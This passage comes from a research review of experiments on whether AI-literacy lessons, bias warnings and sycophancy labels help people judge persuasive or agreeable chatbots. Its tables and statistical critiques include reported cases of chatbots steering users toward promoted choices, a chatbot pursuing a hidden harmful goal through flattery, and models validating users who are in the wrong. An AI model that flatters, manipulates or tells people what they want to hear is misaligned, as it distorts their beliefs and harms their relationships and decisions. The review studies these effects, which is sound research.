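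It is also unclear why the game worked, if it did. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the comparison group did (55.2 against 51.4 on a scale up to 70), but people with higher ratings weren't persuaded less often. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups and didn't predict persuasion either. Most of the gain in self-rated literacy came from statements such as "I can explain how AI is trained". On the two statements about noticing and preventing AI's influence on one's decisions, players rated themselves only about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the difference wasn't significant.

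Players may have learned something that these questionnaires don't measure. They spent about 9.5 minutes with the hotel chatbot, compared with 7 minutes in the other group, and found it more persuasive, yet chose its promoted hotels less often. They may have recognised the persuasion and examined the options more carefully, but with fewer than 50 people per group in that scenario, the result could also be noise.

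Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduced good persuasion as well as bad. They see signs of discernment in how much people paid. Players who donated to the charity gave more on average than donors in the other group ($72 against $63), while those who paid the chatbot when it offered no cause gave less ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, so they don't compare randomly assigned groups. The no-cause averages also come from 11 people in each group.

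### Facts about errors

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether teaching people about ChatGPT's mistakes makes them rely less on its wrong answers. Thirty-six Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for four of the puzzles. Beforehand, 19 students read a text that explained next-word prediction, showed examples of ChatGPT's errors and gave tips on using it well. The other 17 read only a short general introduction to ChatGPT.

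| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted ChatGPT's right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The small drop in over-reliance wasn't significant. But with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 13 points to a decrease of 27, so the lesson could have cut over-reliance nearly in half without the study detecting it. The data are too imprecise to support the title's claim that the lesson "does not reduce" over-reliance.

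The drop in acceptance of right answers was significant. The lesson seems to have made students more reluctant to follow ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was wrong. Puppart and Aru reject general aversion as an explanation, because it should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall slightly in their sample, and the interval is easily compatible with a general drop in acceptance.

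Perhaps the lesson didn't help because students already knew its main message. Students who read it said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it than students who hadn't, but no more about its limitations. They also took no longer to decide whether to accept ChatGPT's answers. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so slowing people down might not have helped either.

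The lesson's advice also didn't fit the task very well. It recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times and having it explain its reasoning, but students were working from screenshots, so they couldn't do either. To catch an error, they had to work through the puzzle themselves, and knowing that models predict the next word doesn't help much with that.

Other written lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to follow wrong advice and to ignore right advice. In another experiment, by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on an AI's mistakes after reading a short warning that it performs worse on data unlike its training data. That warning is more useful than a general one because people can use it to decide which answers to doubt.

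Encouraging general doubt seems to work less well. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau urged people to be sceptical of an AI that gave increasingly bad advice about classifying images. According to their research programme, TRR 318, this didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

### Practice

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to persuasion by first encountering weakened versions of the arguments, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened pathogen. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to AI literacy, arguing that people need to experience a model's failures as well as read about them.

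Research on such inoculation is mostly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation against misinformation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. In five other studies with 7,286 people, however, inoculation helped people spot emotional manipulation but made them better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and other static media, so the results may not carry over to conversations in which the same chatbot is helpful one minute and manipulative the next.

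*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with chatbots in a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail. They then practised predicting whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

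| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was good | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was poor | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Pupils who attended the workshop became choosier mainly about the poor prompts, the opposite of what Puppart and Aru found, although the difference between good and poor prompts didn't grow significantly here. The increase in follow-up questions was large (Cohen's d = 0.80). Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and scored modestly higher on the problems.

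The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the two groups may already have differed. The comparison group got no lesson at all, so some of the benefit may have come from two extra hours of using a chatbot with a teacher present. Pupils also practised getting better answers from a model that wasn't set up to mislead them, and a well-specified prompt does little to protect someone from a chatbot instructed to argue for one side.

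In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training to counter sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user regardless of merit. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. Everyone watched a video that explained sycophancy. After that, 32 of them learned prompting techniques to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for clear prompting.

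For every four wrong items in a person's first ranking, the chatbot's recommendations contained about one more wrong item, which is the problem the training was meant to counter. When people had received the specialised training, the odds that GPT-4o put a person's wrong item in exactly the same position were 74% lower than in the comparison group. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the item somewhere, and people's final rankings didn't improve significantly.

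The study can't show whether learning about sycophancy helps, since both groups learned about it. It tested only the additional training, and with 60 people it couldn't rule out that the training halved the odds of an error carrying over. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may repeat items because they are in the conversation, without any tendency to please. If so, asking the model for criticism won't fully solve the problem, and people would do better not to show it their ranking until it has produced its own.

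### Why the same lesson can look like a success or a failure

It is tempting to conclude that lessons about motives work and lessons about errors don't. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this, because learning that models make mistakes gives people no reason to suspect an attempt to persuade them. But researchers tested the two kinds of lesson on different outcomes:

| Lesson | Content | Outcome | Result |
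|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Motives, with a mention of errors | Political attitudes | About 2 points less movement |
| Fan and colleagues | Practice, with examples of persuasion | Payments and hotel choice | About 9 to 11 points fewer people persuaded |
| Puppart and Aru | Errors, with tips | Accepting answers to puzzles | Fewer right answers accepted; effect on wrong ones unclear |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Sycophancy, with prompting techniques | Accuracy of rankings | No detectable improvement |
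| Clerc and colleagues | Errors, with practice | Handling prompts and answers | More follow-up questions and better judgement of answers |

People do well on the top two outcomes if they resist the chatbot for any reason, but in the other studies they do well only if they can tell good output from bad. A lesson that only made people less willing to go along with an AI would therefore seem to work in a persuasion experiment and seem useless or harmful in a puzzle experiment.

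In Puppart and Aru's study, students accepted 68% of ChatGPT's answers without the lesson and 56% after reading it. A researcher who had measured only this overall rate would have reported that a four-minute text substantially reduced ChatGPT's influence.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't distinguish discernment from general resistance, because every chatbot in them was meant to persuade. Trust in AI stayed steady, which is some evidence against general resistance, but it was measured by questionnaire, and trust ratings didn't predict people's behavior in Fan and colleagues' study. A better test would give some warned people a balanced chatbot. If the warning makes people discerning, they should still learn from the balanced chatbot.

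Even if motives are the right thing to teach about, mentioning them isn't enough. In the four-topic writing experiment, telling people that an autocomplete was biased had no detectable effect. People may remember a warning more easily when a chatbot argues with them than when they accept half a sentence from an autocomplete, which may not feel like an argument. This is only a guess, because the wording and the length of the task also differed. To test it, researchers would have to give the same lesson to people who then use either a chatbot or an autocomplete with the same slant.

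The lessons might also wear off. The longest delay between a lesson and its test in these studies was two days, in Clerc and colleagues' school study. A warning shown just before a conversation doesn't need a lasting effect, but someone has to show it before every conversation, and a company that wants to persuade its users has little reason to do that.

### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

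A lesson could also backfire, because people who know how language models work may think they would notice if one misled them, and so check its answers less.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their score by about four. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study, which paid its 452 participants for accurate self-assessment, replicated the results.

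In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch concludes that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The word "brings" is too strong, because nobody taught the participants anything, and they rated their own literacy. People who generally think highly of themselves will report both high literacy and a high score, even if knowing about AI has no effect on their judgement. Participants also rated their literacy after solving the 20 problems with ChatGPT, and feeling successful could have raised their opinion of their skills.

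Self-ratings are a poor measure of skill. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, found a systematic mismatch between how well 506 people thought they could judge AI-generated health information and how well they actually judged it. So the finding may be that people who think they understand AI are overconfident, which is less surprising.

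Evidence on familiarity with AI also points in both directions. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were extremely familiar with it. But in an experiment described in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026), people who read instructions about AI handed 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. That may have been sensible, since the AI improved their performance on average. Knowledge could make people rely more on a good system and less on a bad one, but an experiment with only one kind of system can't show that.

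The experiments that taught people provide little evidence that teaching raises confidence. Puppart and Aru's students were about as confident in their answers after the lesson (3.58 out of 5) as without it (3.67). Fan and colleagues' game didn't significantly raise people's belief that they could keep AI from influencing them. Both studies were small, and neither tested whether confident people were easier to persuade.

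People who had only watched the video on the history of AI already held that belief strongly, though. On average, they rated the statement that they can prevent AI from influencing their everyday decisions 5.4 out of 7. A few minutes later, 59% of them did what the chatbot was promoting. Some would have donated or picked that hotel anyway, but a third of those whose chatbot had no cause to promote still agreed to pay it.

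## When distrust blocks accurate corrections

Most of the chatbots in the experiments on warnings and disclosures were meant to persuade, so those experiments can't show whether sceptical people reject falsehoods in particular or just believe less of everything. Researchers can distinguish these two responses only if the assistant is sometimes right.

### A warning about a chatbot that was right

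In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

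Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read nothing. Another read a neutral note that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. The last group read a similar message along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

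| Read before the conversation | Change in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.20 | |
| Neutral note on bias | −1.17 | 2% |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photo | −0.86 | 28% |

The strongest message reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The difference between the two partisan messages is small enough to be due to chance, so the photo may have had no additional effect.

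The messages also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of those who read no message ended up rejecting it entirely or choosing the economists' statement instead, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest message.

The figure for the neutral note comes from a regression table in the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Based on the figure's standard error, the note could have reduced persuasion by up to about 17%, so it was probably weaker than the partisan messages but may still have had some effect. The note described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, which gave people little reason to suspect a motive.

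The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%, because some of the change in each group may have been regression to the mean. If regression accounts for 0.3 points of the change in each group, ChatGPT shifted unwarned people's beliefs by 0.90 points and warned people's by 0.56, which is 38% less.

The partisan messages more likely reduced persuasion by making people distrust ChatGPT than by making them rally to their own party's position. If people had been rallying to their party, Republicans who supported rent control should have become more willing to give it up. Instead, the messages reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party.

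It is harder to say whether ChatGPT's corrections were accurate. One of the six "misconceptions" was that the government should balance its budget as a household does, which is partly a value judgement. The claims about tax cuts and immigrant jobs are easier to call false. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of whether distrust stops people from accepting expert opinion, which is usually but not always correct.

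### Arguing with a correct answer

Distrustful people might have stopped paying attention, brushed off ChatGPT's evidence or argued with it. To find out which, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare 2,010 transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative one each time, then do the same for dismissiveness. Each transcript took part in about 60 comparisons per trait. A statistical model turned the wins and losses into scores, much as chess ratings do. If two transcripts have scores a and b, the chance that the judge picks the transcript with score a is

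eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Every conversation lasted three rounds, so people could show a loss of interest only by writing less. People who saw the strongest message wrote more, and they also argued more. They showed little sign of becoming more dismissive, although the researchers measured dismissiveness less reliably.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's intent also pushed back more, and this seemed to protect them. Here, similar behaviour helped people keep a mistaken belief. A researcher therefore can't tell from the number of objections in a chat log whether a warning has improved anyone's judgement.

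As in that experiment, the researchers didn't randomly assign the arguing, so it may not have caused the resistance.

The messages had drawbacks beyond the conversation. After the strongest one, people were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations), which could lead them to miss later corrections. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (by 0.10 standard deviations), whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning left general trust about the same.

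### Why distrustful people move less

Other studies measure how much people already distrust AI and then check who changes their mind. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in one study and 12.3 points more in another. Of the many personal characteristics tested together, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger drops in belief. The estimated drop for people with minimal trust in AI was still typically 9.8 points.

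Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates before elections in several countries. In Canada, voters who talked to chatbots supporting opposite candidates ended up about 10 points apart on a 100-point preference scale. The researchers used an algorithm to rank 19 characteristics by how well they predicted the size of the chatbots' effect. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, but age ranked first in Poland. The researchers label both analyses exploratory and post hoc, so the Canadian result still needs to be tested.

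These findings, which partly inspired Orchinik and Rand's warning, may reflect confounding. Suppose half of a sample is open-minded and half is stubborn. A chatbot lowers belief by 16 points among open-minded people and 8 among stubborn ones, whether or not they trust AI. If 80% of the open-minded people trust AI but only 20% of the stubborn ones do, belief will fall by an average of 14.4 points among people who trust AI and 9.6 among those who don't. Distrust will appear to reduce persuasion by a third even though it has no effect.

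Statistical adjustment helps only with characteristics that the researchers measured. Costello and colleagues adjusted for many, including political views and, in their second study, trust in institutions. But a questionnaire can miss some of the reasons people resist changing their minds.

In the conversations themselves, distrust of AI often seems to be mixed up with other attitudes. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe rereading Costello and colleagues' transcripts in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Some participants resisted because they saw the chatbot as naive, and one called it a model that "can't distinguish nuance". Another was slow to accept official government sources as proof of transparency, and might reject the same evidence from a human. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people how they see the AI before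 the conversation starts, which would at least separate existing distrust from complaints people come up with once they are losing the argument.

Experiments that change how people see the source avoid this problem, but they don't measure the effect of general distrust either. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest message lowered general trust in AI by only 0.10 standard deviations but left agreement with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations higher. If the message had worked only through general trust, a drop of one standard deviation in trust would have to change beliefs by more than two standard deviations, over twice ChatGPT's entire effect. The message more likely worked by changing what people thought of this chatbot's politics. Its effect also didn't detectably depend on how much people had trusted AI beforehand.

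In Costello and colleagues' data, the distrustful participants kept more of their belief in theories that were nearly all false. Even if distrust caused this, it would not have protected them from misinformation, because a professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true.

### When it pays to doubt everything

Whether general scepticism helps depends on how often the assistant misleads. Suppose it makes 100 claims, and a trusting user has a 60% chance of believing each one, whether it is true or misleading. General scepticism halves that chance to 30%. The user gains a point for believing a true claim and loses a point for believing a misleading one.

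| Misleading claims | Trusting user believes | Score | Sceptical user believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 48 true, 12 misleading | +36 | 24 true, 6 misleading | +18 |
| 50 of 100 | 30 true, 30 misleading | 0 | 15 true, 15 misleading | 0 |
| 70 of 100 | 18 true, 42 misleading | −24 | 9 true, 21 misleading | −12 |

The sceptic does better only when more than half of the claims are misleading, and then ignoring the assistant altogether, which scores zero, would be better still. If scepticism affects every claim equally, being half sceptical is never the best policy in this example.

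Two changes to the assumptions make scepticism more attractive. A misleading claim may do more harm than a true one does good, and people may doubt misleading claims more than true ones. Let t be the fraction by which a warning cuts belief in true claims, f the fraction by which it cuts belief in misleading ones, and k the harm of a misleading claim relative to the benefit of a true one. The warning helps if the share of misleading claims is greater than

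t / (t + kf)

The break-even share is one half if t and f are equal and the stakes are equal. It falls to one fifth if a misleading claim does four times as much harm, and to one sixth if the stakes are equal but the warning cuts belief in misleading claims by half and in true ones by only a tenth.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's estimate of t and Orchinik and Rand's estimates of f can't be combined into a threshold for any real warning, because the two teams used different warnings and different topics. The estimate of t is 0.28, and f is 0.48 or 0.24, depending on the calculation. With equal stakes, those values would mean a warning does more good than harm when more than 37% or more than 54% of claims are misleading. To get a usable threshold, researchers would have to test the same warning on both accurate and misleading claims.

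Most assistants seem to be well below these thresholds, judging by how many false claims they make. But that count can understate how often they mislead people, because a chatbot can also mislead with true claims by leaving out the other side.

### Warnings that separate true from false

The better goal is discernment, which means believing true claims more than false ones. Researchers usually measure it as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. A warning improves discernment if it lowers belief in false claims more than belief in true ones. Discernment complements the reliance measures used for decision aids, which record whether people follow right and wrong advice.

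In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle fabrications and a third blatant ones. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Half of them saw a tag beside every answer saying that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

| Answers | No warning | Warning |
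|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers only. Judging by the reported statistics, it is unlikely to have lowered ratings of true ones by more than about 0.1 points. This is better than I would have expected from such a generic notice, given that Puppart and Aru's lesson on ChatGPT's errors made students reject more right answers. One reason may be that Nahar and colleagues avoided obscure topics, so people could often check an answer against what they already knew. For example, one blatant fabrication changed "white" to "neon green". A warning can prompt this kind of check only when people have the relevant knowledge.

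The warning's benefit was also modest. People rated subtle fabrications as inaccurate 32% of the time with the warning and 25% without it, and the warning didn't significantly reduce how often they liked or shared false answers. The researchers had asked an older model to produce the falsehoods, so the rarer mistakes of today's models may be harder to spot.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested people on claims about recent events, which they knew less about. In a preregistered experiment, 749 Americans each rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some first learned about common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and practised spotting them. The full version of the lesson included a reminder that a claim can use such a strategy and still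 be true.

On average, the full lesson widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and close to zero on familiar ones. But people reported their familiarity after the lesson, so the lesson could have affected their answers. It is clearer that the lesson didn't make people cynical, because average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group (5.08 to 5.09).

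The reminder may matter. Guo and colleagues also ran the test on language models playing survey respondents. Without the reminder, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became more doubtful of true claims and worse at telling them from false ones. With it, the same model improved. Human participants didn't show this problem, but the result suggests that lessons about manipulation may backfire by teaching people to treat vivid or emotional writing as a sign of lying. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games that teach manipulation techniques, which found that players became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false.

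Both experiments used short written claims. Warning studies that use live chatbots rarely test both an honest chatbot and a misleading one. Orchinik and Rand tested only persuaders, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, while DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only a corrector.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an otherwise impressive experiment with the same gap. In it, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the interface labelled manipulative tactics such as flattery as they appeared and explained their possible purpose. These people moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for the others, a reduction of 78%. But an interface that made people distrust every assistant would have reduced the shift just as much. Smith and colleagues name indiscriminate distrust as a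 risk.

Live labels could in principle be more selective than a general warning, because a good detector would not label an honest assistant's messages. It is unknown whether this detector would label them. An honest medical chatbot may also use emotional language to get someone to take a symptom seriously, and labeling that message could do harm.

A proper test would randomly assign people to an honest or a misleading chatbot and, within each group, to a warning or none. It would measure whether the warning reduces the misleading chatbot's effect more than the honest one's. Suppose the warning reduces the misleading chatbot's effect by 0.25 standard deviations, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure did, and the honest one's by half as much. By the earlier calculation, detecting the difference would take about 8,000 people, or about 2,900 if answers before and after the chat correlate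 at 0.8 and the analysis adjusts for the earlier ones. Such a study would be large but feasible, since Röttger and colleagues recruited more readers than that to rate paragraphs.

### The case for doubting everything anyway

The strongest reason to be sceptical of every assistant is that users often can't tell an accurate one from a misleading one. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots in Lin and colleagues' research were equally persuasive whether what they said was true or false. If people can't tell the difference during a conversation, they can't follow advice to distrust only the misleading assistants.

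In a commentary on the same experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when their operators instruct them to stay truthful.

Trust may also make people less alert. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news items over four weeks. They were 21 percentage points more accurate with an AI's help. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items, tested immediately after they used the AI, had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fakes. The researchers suggest that people who had learned to rely on the AI stopped scrutinising claims themselves. That is plausible, but the study had no group of sceptical users, so it can't show that scepticism prevents the decline.

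General scepticism therefore makes sense where one false belief could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, and the user can check before acting. It is a worse default for everyday questions to an assistant that is usually right. Others can also easily exploit it. Using only true facts and real photos, DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT less persuasive to both Democrats and Republicans by telling the two groups opposite things about the chatbot's politics. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's answers about tariffs could do the same.

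Whether distrust blocks a correction depends largely on whether people who doubt the assistant check what it says. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the labels asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages and for another point of view in 5.5%, though they may have looked things up elsewhere. Someone who doubts an assistant and doesn't check keeps their earlier belief, which for everyone in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was the misconception.

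## Warning people about a chatbot that agrees with them

People who resist a persuasive chatbot keep the opinion they started with. This does not protect them from a sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with that opinion whether or not it has merit. They may keep the same view but become surer of it. Studies of sycophancy therefore measure how confident or extreme people become, as well as whether they change sides.

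### What agreement does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of what the poster had done in 51% of cases on average.

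The researchers then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

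| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of approval on feeling in the right (1 to 7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Effect of approval on willingness to repair (1 to 7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

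The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. All of these figures compare approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot for comparison, because being challenged may have an effect of its own.

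*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem by having a control group chat about cats and dogs. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to affirm their view, told to question it, or given neither instruction. The second extended this to abortion, immigration and healthcare with 1,019 people and GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, separated facts from validation.

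Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Yet people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Similarly, in 2023, users of the slanted autocomplete noticed its slant three times as often when it went against their views. People who trust themselves to notice bias will mostly be on guard against chatbots that disagree with them.

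### Do ordinary chatbots behave like this?

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, described in Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot, so instructing a chatbot to agree may not make it unrealistically agreeable. People enjoyed both more than the challenging chatbot, but the challenging one drew longer and more developed answers.

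*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise found no significant difference between people's ratings of an ordinary chatbot and their ratings of two sycophantic versions, though people felt less respected by an objective one. How often people changed their opinion didn't differ significantly between the four chatbots either. But users of the objective chatbot shifted 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than users of the ordinary one did.

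Other evidence is more reassuring. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage Willison quoted in a May 2026 blog post. But the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, the subject Cheng and colleagues tested. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time in ratings of how much different models agreed with and flattered users. In the same ratings, chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher than every other model, so experiments that use such instructions can exaggerate how sycophantic ordinary chatbots are.

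### Four versions of one chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the banner above the chat varied:

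- One group saw no banner.
- A second group saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- A third read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The last group read the same warning, plus a sentence saying that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The banner stayed on the screen throughout, unlike the autocomplete warning, which appeared only before the task. Williams-Ceci had suggested that the autocomplete warning might have failed for that reason.

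The AI-identity banner had no significant effect on any measure, as in the political chats. Both explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and lowered trust in its competence and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 each. They also made people less likely to say they would use it again. So at least some people had read the warning and taken it in.

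Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the table, a positive number means the banner helped, by making people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Banner | Less sure of being right: estimate | Largest benefit in the 95% interval | More willing to repair: estimate | Largest benefit in the 95% interval |
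|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI identity | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Sycophancy warning | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Warning plus harms | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues decided that a benefit below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. If the whole interval lay below 0.15, they would conclude that the banner didn't meaningfully help. If the interval lay entirely above zero, they would conclude that it did.

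The effects of the AI-identity banner and the warning that mentioned harms on willingness to repair the relationship clearly meet the first condition. The banner's effect on feeling right is borderline after rounding. The other three results meet neither condition. Both explicit warnings might have made people meaningfully less sure that they were right, and the plain sycophancy warning might have made them meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship. The paper's title, which states that labels don't shift sycophancy's influence, is firmer than these three results justify.

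The experiment was too small to settle whether warnings help. With about 650 people per group, it had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.08 standard deviations. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,450 people per group. Pooling the results for the two explicit warnings gives slightly more precise estimates. Assuming the groups were equal in size, people who saw either warning were 0.085 standard deviations less sure of being right (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.18) and 0.025 more willing to repair the relationship (−0.07 to 0.12). A meaningful improvement in willingness to repair is therefore unlikely, but the warnings may have made people slightly less sure they were right.

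Judging by the confidence intervals from Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the chatbot's approval made people feel more right by about 0.63 standard deviations and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.26. A warning with a benefit of just under 0.15 would therefore undo less than a quarter of the first effect but more than half of the second.

### Is there a gap between perception and influence?

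Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The significance tests alone don't establish this, because the significant and nonsignificant effects were almost the same size. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and how right people felt they were by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not.

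The gap is easier to see when each effect of the warning is set against the effect of sycophancy itself. Cheng and colleagues' live chat used the same scales and a similar chatbot, so it gives a rough benchmark:

| Outcome | Effect of approval rather than disapproval | Effect of the plain sycophancy warning | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | about two thirds |
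| Trust in its competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | about a third |
| Would use it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | about half |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | about an eighth |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | about a quarter |

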